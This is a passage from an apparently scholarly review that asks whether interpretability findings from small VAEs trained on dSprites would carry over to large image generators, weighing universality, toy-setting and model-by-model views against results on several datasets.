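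Their reasoning starts from the undisputed fact that the first layer of a vision model trained on natural images learns Gabor filters, small striped patterns that detect edges at particular angles. If later layers also contain meaningful features, it would be unsurprising for different models to share those features and the connections between them. Olah and colleagues found two such features in four well-known image classifiers (AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and a residual network). One detects curves, and the other detects places where fine texture meets a smooth area, which often mark the edge of an object against a blurred background.

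They describe this evidence as "anecdotal" and the claim as speculative, and compare it to Theodor Schwann's three claims about cells from 1839, the last of which was badly wrong. They write that a proper demonstration would characterise several features, show that the same features form in many models, and then show that the same pattern of weights connects them. Correlated responses would not be enough, because a detector for fur and a detector for dogs' bodies are different features but respond to many of the same photographs.

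If universality holds in its strongest form, researchers could compile a "periodic table of visual features" and look for its entries in each new model. If it is mostly false, they would have to focus on a few important models and hope that these stop changing. Olah and colleagues also allow that some lessons may transfer while others don't.

All four of their networks are convolutional classifiers trained on photographs. Going from a small VAE to a large generator changes the data, the architecture and the objective, which is well beyond what they observed. The Gabor argument also depends on natural images. dSprites has no textures, so a detector of texture boundaries would not help a model trained on it. If shared data produce shared features, universality could hold for every model trained on photographs without extending to a VAE trained on dSprites.

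Roy and colleagues have an argument that fits VAEs better, because they derive it from the training objective. To explain why CES falls as DCI rises, they use a bound on the information $I(x;z)$ that the code carries about the image:

$$I(x;z) \le \sum_i \mathbb{E}_x\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(q(z_i|x)\,\|\,p(z_i)\right)\right]$$

The right-hand side is the KL term from the VAE's loss, averaged over images. A higher β gives this term more weight, so training suppresses the least informative dimensions. The argument doesn't depend on dSprites or on the number of parameters, which is a good reason to expect the fall in CES in a β-VAE of any size.

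The bound limits the total information but not how the model divides it among its dimensions. If the encoder records position and scale with equal precision, two dimensions that each hold a mixture of both can incur exactly the same penalty as two that hold one each. The bound therefore doesn't explain why a dimension would specialise. It also gives no reason to expect the same behaviour from a diffusion transformer (DiT), which trains without this penalty.

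In their follow-up on tabular data, Roy and colleagues acknowledge that their earlier work relied on the general-mechanism view without testing it. They say nearly all mechanistic research on VAEs makes the critical assumption that findings from images are general properties of how VAEs compute.

#### Known factors as a check on methods

A more practical defence of toy data is that researchers can use them to check a method's results. To tell whether a method has correctly found the components that respond to position, a researcher must know the position and be able to change it while keeping everything else constant. dSprites allows both. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) write in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that research on language models has no true concept labels, so nobody can check whether a method has recovered the "real" variables. If sentiment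 and topic always change together in the available text, no analysis of that text can separate them.

Known factors can also come from test images, so this defence is wrong to assume that they have to come from toy training data. Olah and colleagues drew curves with chosen orientations, curvatures and backgrounds and showed them to a network trained on photographs. They suggest testing a dog-head detector in the same way, using a 3D model rendered from different angles. However, a network may treat rendered images differently from the photographs it learned from.

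It also assumes that knowing the factors is enough to check a claim about a circuit. A researcher who uses dSprites knows that the heart moved, but not which channels should carry the movement. If a method identifies the wrong channels, the researcher would need a network with known internal workings to detect the mistake. Olah and colleagues came close to building one when they set the weights of a curve-detecting circuit by hand, following their own account of the original, and closely reproduced its behaviour.

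*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, a reply to critics hosted on a Stanford website, defends ambitious theories of neural networks and compares doing without them to doing epidemiology without genetics. But it also urges researchers to analyse problems that matter, rather than only toy problems chosen to illustrate a method.

### Products of the toy setting

The first argument against carrying the VAE findings over to large generative models is that a small VAE has little to encode. Identifying any one dSprites image takes only 19.5 bits, and a VAE with ten latent dimensions could give each of the five factors its own dimension and leave five unused. The factors and the prior's dimensions are both independent, so a model that assigned one factor to each dimension might only be reflecting its data and its training penalty.

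A photograph has far more properties than this, and networks seem to represent them by using the same neuron for several properties. Olah and colleagues found a neuron in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cats' legs. They explain such neurons by superposition, in which a network spreads a feature across neurons that mainly represent other things. A space with $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ perpendicular directions but exponentially many nearly perpendicular ones, so a layer can hold many more features than it has neurons. This works as long as the features that share neurons rarely occur together.

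dSprites offers neither the motive nor the opportunity for superposition. There are fewer factors than dimensions, and every image has a position, a scale and an orientation, so the factors always occur together. A small VAE may therefore never face the problem that makes larger networks hard to interpret.

Räuker, Ho and colleagues (2022) make the broader critique in *Toward Transparent AI*, a survey of more than 300 works on the insides of neural networks. They call the state of interpretability research "largely unproductive" and ask for benchmarks and diagnostic uses. They also distinguish intrinsic methods, which train a network to be easier to study, from post hoc methods, which analyse a network after training. By that definition, β-VAE's penalty is intrinsic and activation patching is post hoc. Patching a β-VAE therefore tests a post hoc method on a network that its designers had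 already tried to make interpretable. Success is weak evidence that patching would work on a generator trained only to produce good images.

Räuker and colleagues list several hazards that apply directly to the VAE studies. Methods that interpret neurons from their responses to a dataset depend on the variety of the examples and the quality of the labels. The effect of altering one neuron can depend on the context and on which others the researcher alters. Some neurons are also "frivolous", which means a researcher could remove them or merge them with others without harming the network. A researcher who finds that such a neuron responds to position has learned little about how the network works.

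Stephen Casper, a co-author of the survey, develops the criticism in *The Engineer’s Interpretability Sequence*, a twelve-post series on the gap between interpretability research and its engineering applications. He objects that researchers tend to choose tasks that a person could solve with a short program. This makes the mechanism easy to guess, whereas people use neural networks for tasks that nobody can program. dSprites fits his description because a program can find a shape's horizontal position by averaging the column numbers of the white pixels. No comparably short program can tell whether someone in a portrait looks young.

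Casper also criticises papers that show a few attractive circuits out of thousands of candidates, and methods that need a lot of expert labour for each network. He wants researchers to test an interpretation by using it, for example to predict behaviour on unusual inputs, to guide an edit, or to replace the network with something simpler. The VAE studies, which appeared after he wrote, avoid the first complaint because Roy and colleagues report averages over whole sets of models instead of selected neurons. They do less well on usefulness, because the follow-up only correlates intervention specificity with performance on downstream tasks, and nobody used a circuit to predict or repair anything.

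Casper's argument shows that success on easy tasks is poor evidence about hard ones. It doesn't show that large models use different mechanisms. A large generator also has to put an object somewhere in the picture, and might do so in a simple way. Later sceptical writing has a similar limit:

- *Unboxing the Black Box (2025)*, a survey, warns that findings from toy models may not apply directly to large networks, while also hoping that knowledge transfer between models will speed up research.
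- *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* disputes the idea that interpretability will reveal principles that predict how systems change with scale. Its objection is that researchers mostly use interpretability after the fact and have shown little ability to predict.
- Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, point out that Google DeepMind announced in March 2025 that it was giving this research lower priority. That was a judgement about where to spend effort, and has no direct bearing on whether a particular circuit recurs.

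The toy-setting view also has a problem, because the codes that small VAEs learn are not very clean. Judging by its DCI score, even β-VAE mixed several factors in its dimensions on dSprites, so independent factors and spare dimensions were evidently not enough to produce a clean code. Small VAEs may have less structure to explain, and less that could carry over to large models, than either side supposes.

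### Portable methods and local findings

*Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) treats the question as a sampling problem. Trott, a cognitive scientist, points out that researchers in his field draw conclusions about people in general from a sample. Interpretability researchers also want general conclusions, but they can't say what population their models represent. Trott defines a model instance by its architecture, initial parameters and training data. By that definition, the extended study covers ninety instances, but nearly all of them share one encoder and decoder design, so they represent a narrow population.

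It is also unclear what it would mean for two models to have the "same" circuit, because the numbering of components is arbitrary. Position might occupy the third latent dimension in one VAE and the seventh in another that differs only in its random seed, so a circuit that links "position" to "dimension 3" can't generalise as it stands. Trott proposes five ways circuits might correspond. The table applies them to VAEs and gives examples of testable claims.

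| Axis | What the two models share | Example for a VAE |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | Components that do the same job | Some component moves the object without resizing it |
| Positional | The location of those components, as a layer number or a relative depth | Factors separate in the last step of the encoder |
| Developmental | The stage of training at which they form | Position gets its own dimension before orientation does |
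| Relational | Their connections to other components | Shared convolutional features feed separate latent dimensions |
| Configurational | Their geometry in the weights or activations | Position lies along a straight line in the code |

Trott treats functional correspondence as the minimum and the other four kinds of correspondence as further evidence. A DiT could easily have a component that moves an object without resizing it. But a DiT has no ten-number code at the end of an encoder, so the positional and relational examples would need rewriting before anyone could test them.

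Trott doesn't conclude that every model has to be studied from scratch. In his case study of small language models, one kind of attention head appeared at consistent times during training, but its location in the model was less consistent. *Start Making Sense(s) (2025)* describes a similar difference between timing and location. Trott wants a theory that predicts which parts of a finding will recur, and he suggests looking for functions that follow from the training objective instead of from human concepts. Position is a reasonable candidate, since a VAE can't reconstruct a heart shape without putting it in the right place. "Young", one of the labels in CelebA, is a weaker candidate, because a model could reconstruct a portrait without representing age as a single property.

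Trott considers the objection that automated tools might eventually map every new model, so nobody would need to generalise. He replies that researchers would still need a theory to describe how those maps resemble each other.

*Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research (2026)* describes the assumption researchers make when they use a small model as a proxy for a large one, which is that a given treatment has the same effect on a given outcome in both. The paper distinguishes proxies that are scaled-down versions of the target from proxies that belong to a different model family. Going from a VAE to a DiT requires the assumption to hold across families, and it can be stated only for treatments that apply to both models. Moving an object in the input is one such treatment, but raising β is not, because a standard DiT has no β.

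Joshi and colleagues reach a similar position from causal inference. Patching a component shows that the edit changes the output under the conditions tested, but not that the component is *the* mechanism or that it works the same way elsewhere. They propose specifying the quantity of interest, the allowed interventions, and the explanations that fit the evidence equally well. They argue that a mathematical guarantee holds regardless of model size when the data satisfy its assumptions. On this account, researchers can carry over the conditions for a valid conclusion, but not the conclusion itself. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) likewise warns against extending mechanistic interpretations beyond their evidence.

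In their follow-up, Roy and colleagues took the approach that the model-by-model view recommends. They repeated the same four kinds of intervention and all the measurements on tabular data, and concluded that guidance from image models doesn't transfer reliably.

#### Whether the methods carry over

The methods don't automatically transfer either. One design change, VQ-VAE's use of a codebook, was enough to make CES fail. Its value was near zero, which Roy and colleagues attribute to the measure, since varying a number smoothly makes little sense when the code comes from a codebook.

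Their path-specific patching has a different problem. Let $C(l)$ be the change in the code when the researcher replaces all of layer $l$'s activations with those from another image. The follow-up defines the layer's direct contribution as

$$\mathrm{direct}(l) = C(l) - C(l+1),$$

with the value after the final layer set to zero. Because patching a whole layer in a chain always carries the full effect, $C(l)$ is the same at every layer. The differences cancel, and the last layer gets all the credit whatever the network does. Patching may be more informative in a DiT, where information can bypass a layer, but Roy and colleagues state their decomposition only for encoders without such bypasses.

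*Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026) challenges the other half of the model-by-model view as well, that findings have to be established again for each model. The researchers transferred tools built inside one language model to others through a linear map between the models' activations. The tools included a direction that scores answers for correctness and a probe that detects sentiment. The transferred tools worked nearly as well as the target model's own when the researchers fitted the map on the kind of text the tools are used on, and generally worse when they fitted it on other text.

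This is good evidence that some findings about language models are reusable, but the method would be hard to extend to small VAEs. Fitting the map requires running both models on the same inputs, and the map can carry over only the part of a direction along which those inputs vary. A VAE trained on dSprites has learned nothing about photographs, so a map from it to a generator could cover little beyond white shapes. Finding a direction that detects a property also establishes less than finding a circuit, which requires explaining how the network computes and uses that property.

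### Predictions for a model a thousand times larger

A model a thousand times the size of the small VAEs would have about 500 million parameters, less than a tenth as many as the smallest generator in the earlier table. None of these writers has published a forecast for that experiment, but their arguments imply the predictions below for three different models of that size.

| Model with 500 million parameters | General mechanisms | Toy setting | Model by model |
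|---|---|---|---|
| β-VAE with ten latent dimensions, trained on dSprites | CES falls as β rises, and factors separate late in the encoder, as in the small model | The same, because the data and the bottleneck are unchanged | The interventions work, but the pattern may or may not recur |
| The same β-VAE, trained on photographs | The pattern survives, with different factors | Most dimensions mix many properties | The small model is an unreliable guide to the result |
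| DiT trained on captioned photographs | Some components are selective for position, scale or shape, and connect in familiar ways | Components are barely more selective than random groups | Selective components may exist, but the small VAE doesn't show where |

The dSprites experiment would measure the effect of size, but it couldn't distinguish the general-mechanism view from the toy-setting view, since both lead to the same prediction. Training the larger β-VAE on photographs would distinguish them. The DiT matters most in practice, but results from it would be the hardest to interpret because it differs from the small VAE in so many ways. If researchers found no familiar structure in it, that would fit both the toy-setting view and the model-by-model view.

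Any claim of selectivity would also need a control like the random groups in the VAE follow-up, since a moderate score in a large model would be hard to interpret without one.

The model-by-model view is the safest of the three, partly because it rules out so little, but it could still be wrong. Researchers could study a small VAE, write down what they expect to find in a large model, then examine the large model and count how often they were right. If their predictions repeatedly beat those of people who had never studied the small VAE, the small model would be a useful guide to the large one.

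To run "the same analysis" on a large model, researchers would have to choose which latent numbers, or which combinations of them, to vary. The follow-up decodes each image at 51 settings of every latent dimension, or 510 times for a ten-number code. Qwen-Image uses 260,000 numbers for a large picture, so the same procedure would take about 13 million decodings per image.

### Five dividing questions

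The three views part on five questions:

1. Do the findings survive a change of data when the model stays small? The toy-setting view depends on the answer being no, and researchers can test this without a large model.
2. What takes the place of a latent dimension in a large generator? Candidates include single neurons, directions in a layer and the features of a sparse autoencoder. If none of them works like a latent dimension, the general-mechanism view has nothing to apply to.
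3. Do image generators contain circuits that researchers can isolate and test? It matters here whether a generator learned from toy images or from photographs, since a circuit found only in the former would favour the toy-setting view.
4. What does size do to a circuit when the design and the data stay the same? Families of language and vision models allow this comparison, which nobody has yet made for VAEs.
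5. Is a recovered causal graph unique, or would other graphs fit the same interventions equally well? All three views take for granted that there is a definite finding to carry over. If several graphs fit, two models could seem to agree or disagree only because of how the researchers chose among them.

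## Whether the findings survive a change of data

The simplest test of the toy-setting view is to train the same small VAE on photographs. If clean structure depends on simple images with independent factors, it should disappear.

Roy and colleagues come close to this test in their extended study. They trained the same convolutional network, with ten latent dimensions and the same penalty weights, on dSprites, 3DShapes, MPI3D, CelebA and SmallNORB. But the amount of training also varied, because every model made thirty passes through its dataset, whatever its size, in batches of 512. The SmallNORB models received about 1,400 updates and the MPI3D models about 61,000, so short training may explain some of the results on SmallNORB.

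### One network, five datasets

The table compares the standard VAE with β-VAE. Its last column gives the correlation between CES and DCI across the types of VAE other than VQ-VAE.

| Dataset | DCI, standard VAE | DCI, β-VAE | CES, standard VAE | CES, β-VAE | Correlation of CES and DCI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | 0.100 | 0.305 | 8.23 | 5.02 | −0.947 |
| 3DShapes | 0.669 | 0.805 | 22.85 | 18.84 | −0.977 |
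| MPI3D | – | – | 4.72 | 2.62 | – |
| CelebA | 0.099 | 0.087 | 15.86 | 14.85 | 0.184 |
| SmallNORB | 0.268 | 0.223 | 3.40 | 2.37 | 0.492 |

MPI3D has no DCI scores because the calculation gave infinite values for several models.

The choice of dataset affects DCI much more than the choice of VAE. On 3DShapes, the standard VAE scores the same as a dimension that is equally important for about 1.8 of the six factors. The equivalent figure is 4.3 of five factors on dSprites and 8 of ten attributes on CelebA. The code for CelebA's photographs is therefore badly mixed, as the toy-setting view predicts, but so is the code for dSprites. The standard VAE's DCI differs almost as much between dSprites and 3DShapes, both rendered datasets, as between CelebA and 3DShapes.

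Roy and colleagues' correlations support a trade-off between CES and DCI only on dSprites and 3DShapes, although their conclusion says it appeared in every dataset. On CelebA and SmallNORB the correlations are positive and too weak to distinguish from chance, and on MPI3D they had no usable DCI scores. The published averages of the mutual information gap on MPI3D have a correlation of about +0.71 with CES. With five types of VAE, that could also be due to chance, but a trade-off would produce a negative correlation.

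β-VAE's trade-off of lower CES for higher DCI held only partly across datasets. Its CES was lower than the standard VAE's on all five, by 6% (CelebA) to 45% (MPI3D), but its DCI was higher on only two. This fits Roy and colleagues' information bound, which accounts for weaker latent dimensions but not for more specialised ones.

The published averages for 3DShapes reproduce the reported correlation of −0.977 only if DIP-VAE-II is left out. With all five VAE types, the corrected correlation is about −0.92, which is still a strong trade-off. DIP-VAE-II was probably left out because one of its three models had dead latent dimensions, which made that model's DCI infinite.

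DIP-VAE-II's results on 3DShapes conflict with Roy and colleagues' explanation of the trade-off. They argue that it comes from suppressing dimensions, and that types such as FactorVAE and DIP-VAE-II show little or none of it because they reorganise information instead. But on 3DShapes, DIP-VAE-II had the highest DCI of all the types (0.867) and a CES 15% below the standard VAE's. With β-VAE left out, the correlation between DCI and CES across the other four types is about −0.99, so the trade-off on 3DShapes isn't specific to β-VAE's penalty.

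Whether factors separate in the last step of the encoder also depends on the dataset. Latent-layer modularity reached 0.802 on 3DShapes, but no type of VAE scored above 0.034 on MPI3D or above 0.026 on SmallNORB. Roy and colleagues conclude that modularity depends mainly on the structure of the data, and their results support this.

### Does β-VAE run out of dimensions?

Roy and colleagues propose that how well β-VAE works depends on the number of factors that vary in the data. β-VAE beat the standard VAE on dSprites (five factors) and 3DShapes (six), but did worse on MPI3D (seven) and CelebA (ten). They infer that its penalty switches off some latent dimensions, which does no harm when there are dimensions to spare but leaves too few (a "capacity bottleneck") when the number of factors approaches ten.

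SmallNORB is a counterexample. It has five factors, like dSprites, but β-VAE had a lower DCI than the standard VAE on SmallNORB. Roy and colleagues attribute this to the small size of the dataset, which adds a second explanation for the one dataset that doesn't fit the rule. Which model did better also depends on the score, because β-VAE had a higher mutual information gap than the standard VAE on the same dataset (0.115 compared with 0.097).

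On MPI3D, the evidence for worse disentanglement is a fall in the mutual information gap from 0.085 to 0.049. Roy and colleagues also list a 0.151 fall in DCI, but DCI was infinite for several models, so it is unclear how they calculated this. They name FactorVAE as the best type on MPI3D and say it did slightly better than the standard VAE, but its mutual information gap was 0.079, lower than the standard VAE's and well below DIP-VAE-II's 0.105.

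Their count of active dimensions is the strongest evidence against the rule. They treat a dimension as active if its CES is above 1. By that measure, β-VAE kept eight active dimensions for MPI3D's seven factors, seven for SmallNORB's five, and all ten on the other datasets. It never had fewer active dimensions than factors. The threshold is crude, particularly for colour images, where CES is generally higher. But if the count is roughly right, β-VAE was not short of dimensions on MPI3D, where it left two of its ten unused.

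Every model in the study had ten latent dimensions, so the effect of using more or fewer wasn't tested. Roy and colleagues acknowledge that twenty or fifty dimensions might have removed the problem. Extra dimensions may not help, though, because VAEs leave dimensions unused even without a heavier penalty. In *Sparsity in Variational Autoencoders* (2018), an ordinary VAE trained on handwritten digits left some of its sixteen latent dimensions inactive. *Sparse Autoencoders, Again?* (2025) explains why the same dimensions tend to stay inactive for every image. The decoder can't easily distinguish an unused dimension from one in use on a single sample, so training favours a fixed set of active dimensions.

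#### A threshold for using a dimension

A simplified model suggests that the limit comes from the images. Suppose the encoder and decoder are linear, and the reconstruction error is the squared error divided by $2s^2$, where $s$ is a constant. Let $\lambda$ be the variance of the data along one direction, such as the pattern of pixels that brighten and darken together when an object moves. If one latent dimension encodes that direction, the decoder weight $w$ that minimises the loss satisfies

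$$w^2 = \lambda - \beta s^2.$$

When $\lambda$ is less than $\beta s^2$, no real weight satisfies this, so the best choice is $w = 0$ and the dimension carries no information. The condition depends on how much of the image a factor changes, but not on the number of factors or latent dimensions. Raising β from 1 to 4 quadruples the threshold, so factors that affect few pixels are lost first.

Results from the team that created MPI3D fit this account, although real VAEs are not linear. In *On the Transfer of Inductive Bias from Simulation to the Real World* (2019), Gondal and colleagues photographed a robot arm holding small objects. Some of their best VAEs separated camera height, background colour, object size and the arm's two movements fairly well. They did poorly on some shapes, such as pyramids and cones, and on similar colours, such as olive and brown. The researchers suggest this is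 because these factors change the pixels less.

The two explanations lead to different predictions. If β-VAE has too few dimensions, adding more should restore its lead on MPI3D, and so should holding two of the seven factors constant. If small pixel effects are the cause, neither change should help much, but enlarging the objects in the images should.

Another way to study capacity is to limit the active units directly. *Fundamental Limits of Neural Network Sparsification* (2026) describes VAEs with ten latent dimensions, trained on dSprites and 3DShapes, with one sparse autoencoder (SAE) attached to the convolutional features and another to the latent code. The first expands 4,096 activations into 8,192 features, and the second expands the ten latent values into twenty. The researchers keep only the strongest features in each SAE and progressively reduce how many they keep. The paper's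 subtitle refers to a "catastrophic interpretability collapse". Both datasets consist of rendered images with independent factors, so a collapse on both would be little evidence of what happens with photographs.

### From images to tables

In their follow-up, Roy and colleagues changed the data more drastically. They trained 75 models, one for each combination of five types of VAE, five datasets and three seeds. Four of the datasets are tables, on income, credit default, bank marketing and wine quality. The fifth, dSprites, is the only image dataset. All the networks are fully connected, but those for dSprites have hidden layers twice as wide, so the dSprites and tabular models differ in more than their data.

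β-VAE reacted very differently to the tables. The next table compares it with the standard VAE on each dataset.

| Dataset | Input values per example | β-VAE's CES relative to the standard VAE's | β-VAE's reconstruction error relative to the standard VAE's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Income | About 100 | 0.4% | 1.99 times |
| Bank Marketing | About 50 | 22% | 2.66 times |
| Wine Quality | 11 | 32% | 2.40 times |
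| Credit Default | 23 | 54% | 2.13 times |
| dSprites | 4,096 | 79% | 1.06 times |

On Adult Income, CES fell 260-fold, from 0.078 to 0.0003, though the exact ratio means little because the second number is so close to zero. β-VAE's reconstruction error there was 0.951 to three decimal places in all three seeds. A decoder that ignored the code and produced the same average record every time would give this result.

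Roy and colleagues attribute the difference to redundancy. Neighbouring pixels carry much the same information but the columns of a table do not, so the same penalty is more restrictive for a table. The threshold above leads to the same conclusion. Moving a heart changes dozens of pixels, so a latent dimension that encodes its position reduces the error in all of them. A dimension that encodes someone's age may improve only a few columns. Credit Default, the table with the mildest collapse, contains groups of columns for bills and for payments. If the columns within a group tend to rise and fall together, one dimension can improve many of them at once.

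The collapse therefore has less to do with the difference between images and tables than with how strong β = 4 is relative to the data. Roy and colleagues acknowledge that they used only one penalty setting for each type of VAE. Training on the tables with a lower β, chosen so that accuracy drops about as much as it did on dSprites, would show whether any difference remains.

#### CES and reconstruction error

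CES correlates strongly with reconstruction error, at −0.886 across the 75 models and −0.888 for the tables alone. CES might therefore measure little more than how well a model reconstructs its input. Roy and colleagues reply that poor reconstruction is how the penalty lowers CES, not a confound, and they give three reasons for thinking that CES still measures something more.

- Models with similar errors can differ in CES. On Credit Default, the standard VAE, FactorVAE and DIP-VAE-II all had errors of about 0.25, and their CES values were 0.160, 0.157 and 0.183.
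- All the types had similar errors on dSprites (0.245 to 0.271), but still differed in CES.
- The order of the types stayed the same after the researchers statistically removed the effect of reconstruction error, although the differences became smaller.

The first and third points have some force. The second is weak, because CES and error have a correlation of about −0.85 across the five dSprites averages. Roy and colleagues also support the second point with their significant comparisons between types, but those tests pooled all five datasets. dSprites alone provides three pairs for each comparison, too few for their test to produce a p-value below 0.25.

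Even if they are right about the mechanism, a low CES does not by itself show that the penalty changed how the model organises its code. A standard VAE that stopped training early would also reconstruct badly and have a low CES, without any pressure to organise its code differently. Comparing such a model with a β-VAE that has the same reconstruction error would show how much of the fall in CES comes from the penalty.

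#### Modularity and rankings

Average modularity was 0.092 on the tables, about 26% lower than the 0.125 on dSprites. The main text gives the difference as a factor of 1.4, but the abstract gives it as "approximately 50%". Roy and colleagues attribute the fall to correlations between the columns of a table. Their modularity score is only slightly above the level for random groups of inputs, so a difference of 0.033 is hard to interpret. β-VAE, unlike the average, scored higher on the tables (0.132) than on dSprites (0.087).

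The order of the VAE types by CES hardly changed between dSprites and tabular data, although the follow-up's title says that image-domain interpretability "fails" on tabular data. On dSprites, the standard VAE and DIP-VAE-II came first, followed by FactorVAE, β-VAE and β-TC-VAE. On the tables, the order was DIP-VAE-II, the standard VAE, FactorVAE, β-TC-VAE and β-VAE. The size of the differences changed far more than the ranking. β-VAE had the highest modularity on tabular data and the highest score on Roy and colleagues' adapted version of DCI, although they write that it was worst there by every measure.

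They tested whether any of the measures predicts how useful a code is for a later task. Intervention specificity did best, correlating at 0.460 with a standard measure of classification performance. It also correlated at −0.542 with robustness. Both figures pool models from different datasets, and some datasets are easier to classify than others, so a practitioner can't rely on them to choose between models on one dataset.

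Roy and colleagues say their "image-domain" results are best read as dSprites results until someone repeats the work on other images. The follow-up shows that the type of data can change a small VAE drastically, but not what effect photographs would have.

### What happened on CelebA

CelebA is the only dataset in the extended study with natural images of many different subjects. On CelebA, no penalty raised DCI above the standard VAE's 0.099, and the other continuous VAE types scored between 0.073 and 0.087.

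Roy and colleagues blame correlated attributes, and the objective shows how these could cause trouble. Suppose one latent dimension encodes whether a person looks male and another encodes whether they have a beard. If the two dimensions follow bell curves with a correlation of $\rho$, their total correlation, the statistical dependence that FactorVAE penalises, is

$$\mathrm{TC} = -\tfrac{1}{2}\ln(1-\rho^2).$$

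With $\rho = 0.8$, the total correlation is about 0.51. FactorVAE multiplies it by a weight of 10, which adds about 5.1 to the loss. In β-VAE, total correlation is part of the KL term, so with β = 4 it contributes about 2.0.

The model can avoid this penalty by mixing the attributes. One dimension could encode what they have in common, roughly the sum of "male" and "beard". The other could encode the difference between them, which separates clean-shaven men from bearded ones. These two dimensions are uncorrelated, and the decoder can still recover both attributes. But each dimension now helps to predict both, which lowers DCI. When the attributes are independent, a code with one dimension per attribute is penalised no more than any other. So on correlated data, a penalty meant to produce one factor per dimension can favour dimensions that mix factors.

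DCI also has trouble with correlated attributes. If the "male" dimension is noisy, a decision tree that predicts "male" will use the "beard" dimension as further evidence. The importance table then shows mixing even when the code has one dimension for each attribute.

This mechanism is plausible, but the CelebA results don't establish that penalties did harm. In the extended study, β-TC-VAE had the same objective as the standard VAE, yet its DCI of 0.081 differed from the standard VAE's by 0.018, which is more than the gap between the standard VAE and β-VAE (0.012). β-VAE also had the highest mutual information gap, at 0.007 compared with 0.004 for the standard VAE, although all these values are close to zero. The safest conclusion is that no type of VAE learned a code that lined up with the ten labels.

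The labels leave out most of what varies in a portrait, which may lower DCI scores more than correlation does. A VAE that encoded background brightness in one dimension and head angle in another could have a well-organised code and still score low.

The modularity scores on CelebA are harder to explain. DIP-VAE-II scored 0.676 and β-VAE 0.352, both above the standard VAE's 0.241, even though their DCI was lower. Roy and colleagues suggest that the models form separate circuits, each encoding a mixture of correlated attributes. The intervention is also less clean than on dSprites because, without matched pairs of portraits, the responses to a change of attribute will partly reflect other changes in the image.

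### Separating photographs from correlation

CelebA differs from dSprites in at least three ways: its images are photographs, its attributes are correlated, and much of its variation is unlabeled. Other researchers have changed these properties more selectively. They measured how well codes line up with factors but did not patch activations, so their results concern the code, not the circuits that produce it.

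#### Photographs with independent factors

Gondal and colleagues changed only the realism of the images. They used three cameras to photograph a robot arm moving objects through every combination of seven factors, which gave more than a million photographs with independent, fully labelled factors. They also rendered two versions of the scene, one simple and one almost indistinguishable from the photographs. On each of the three versions they trained 90 VAEs with ten latent dimensions, covering six types of VAE, five penalty settings and three seeds, for a total of 270.

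Reconstruction was worst on the photographs, but the types of VAE behaved similarly on all three versions. Training on one version and testing on another was much less successful. VAEs trained on the simple renderings could not reconstruct photographs at all. Those trained on the realistic renderings usually got the background colour, camera height and arm position right, but often got the object wrong.

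The choice of model did carry over. The researchers picked the model type and settings that did best on a rendered version of the data, trained that combination on photographs, and compared it with a randomly chosen one. The picked combination won 72% of the time when chosen on realistic renderings and 78% when chosen on simple ones, compared with 50% for chance. The better result from simpler images is surprising, and the difference may be noise.

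This seems to conflict with the extended study, where the best type of VAE changed from one dataset to the next. The results probably differ because Gondal and colleagues kept the scene and the factors the same. A researcher using toy data to choose a method should therefore make the data resemble the target in what varies, but may not need to make it look realistic. This supports a limited form of the general-mechanism view, in which lessons about training can carry over even though a trained network's code may be useless on the new images.

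#### Factors that vary as they do in nature

*On Disentangled Representations Learned From Correlated Data* (Träuble et al., 2020) studies correlated factors directly. *Towards Nonlinear Disentanglement in Natural Data with Temporal Sparse Coding* (Klindt, Schott et al., 2020) cites it for the point that real factors may depend on each other, and confirms this by measuring the outlines of moving objects in YouTube videos and in footage recorded by a car. For example, an object's position and size change together as it moves. Most changes between frames are small, with occasional large jumps.

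They used these measurements to build Natural Sprites, a dataset of simple shapes whose positions and sizes follow the videos. Its images are about as simple as those in dSprites, so the main change is in how the factors vary. They tested it with SlowVAE, which trains on pairs of successive images and is designed on the assumption that most factors change little between them. SlowVAE's DCI was 0.654 on dSprites, where such changes were generated artificially, and 0.189 on Natural Sprites. Ada-GVAE, another VAE that trains on pairs, fell from 0.390 to 0.218.

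Klindt and colleagues report that breaking the dependence between factors had no clear effect on disentanglement. This is a reason not to attribute every failure on natural data, including the one on CelebA, to correlated factors. It may matter more that an object in Natural Sprites keeps the same orientation in both images of a pair, so methods that learn from changes between the images get no examples of rotation.

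SlowVAE did better on real outlines of pedestrians. When Klindt and colleagues matched each factor with a latent dimension, the correlations averaged 0.80 for frames about 0.15 seconds apart. In one model, they were 0.95 for vertical position, 0.81 for horizontal position and 0.95 for size. The outlines have natural shapes and motion, but no texture, lighting or background. Evidently a model can learn separate dimensions for position and size without artificial data, at least when it learns from successive frames and little else in the picture varies.

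#### Reusing a trained encoder

Dapueto, Noceti and Odone (2024), in *Transferring disentangled representations*, tested whether an encoder trained on rendered images keeps its structure on photographs. They trained VAEs on pairs of rendered images that differ in one factor, which gave the models much more help than Roy and colleagues' VAEs had. They applied the encoders to new datasets and trained classifiers to predict each factor, both from the whole code and from the single dimension that encoded the factor best. The gap between the two results shows how far information about the factor has spread across dimensions.

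Between similar rendered datasets, the structure survived. Encoders trained on dSprites and tested on a coloured version of it predicted horizontal position with 76.3% accuracy from the whole code and 74.9% from one dimension. On photographs of objects on a turntable, encoders trained on coloured dSprites gave these results:

| Factor | Whole code | Best single dimension |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 38.6% | 33.2% |
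| Rotation within the picture | 34.6% | 11.5% |
| Which of 100 objects | 23.3% | 13.4% |

One dimension encoded mostly size, while information about rotation was spread over several. The average DCI was about 0.10, compared with 0.43 on coloured dSprites. On a second set of photographs, which has cluttered backgrounds and unlabelled variation, DCI was about 0.08. The same encoders still identified an object's category in these photographs, out of 51, with 86.4% accuracy, but the best single dimension alone reached only 36.7%. Part of that gap is unavoidable, because one number can't easily represent 51 unordered categories.

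Random noise in the background of dSprites was enough to reduce DCI to 0.22, so the loss of structure isn't specific to photographs. Further training on the new images, without labels, usually improved the predictions but did little to improve how the code was organised. On the cluttered photographs, it lowered the DCI of the encoders trained on coloured dSprites from about 0.08 to 0.06, although their predictions became slightly more accurate. This conflicts with the statement by Dapueto and colleagues that the extra training never did any harm.

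## What takes the place of a latent dimension in a large generator

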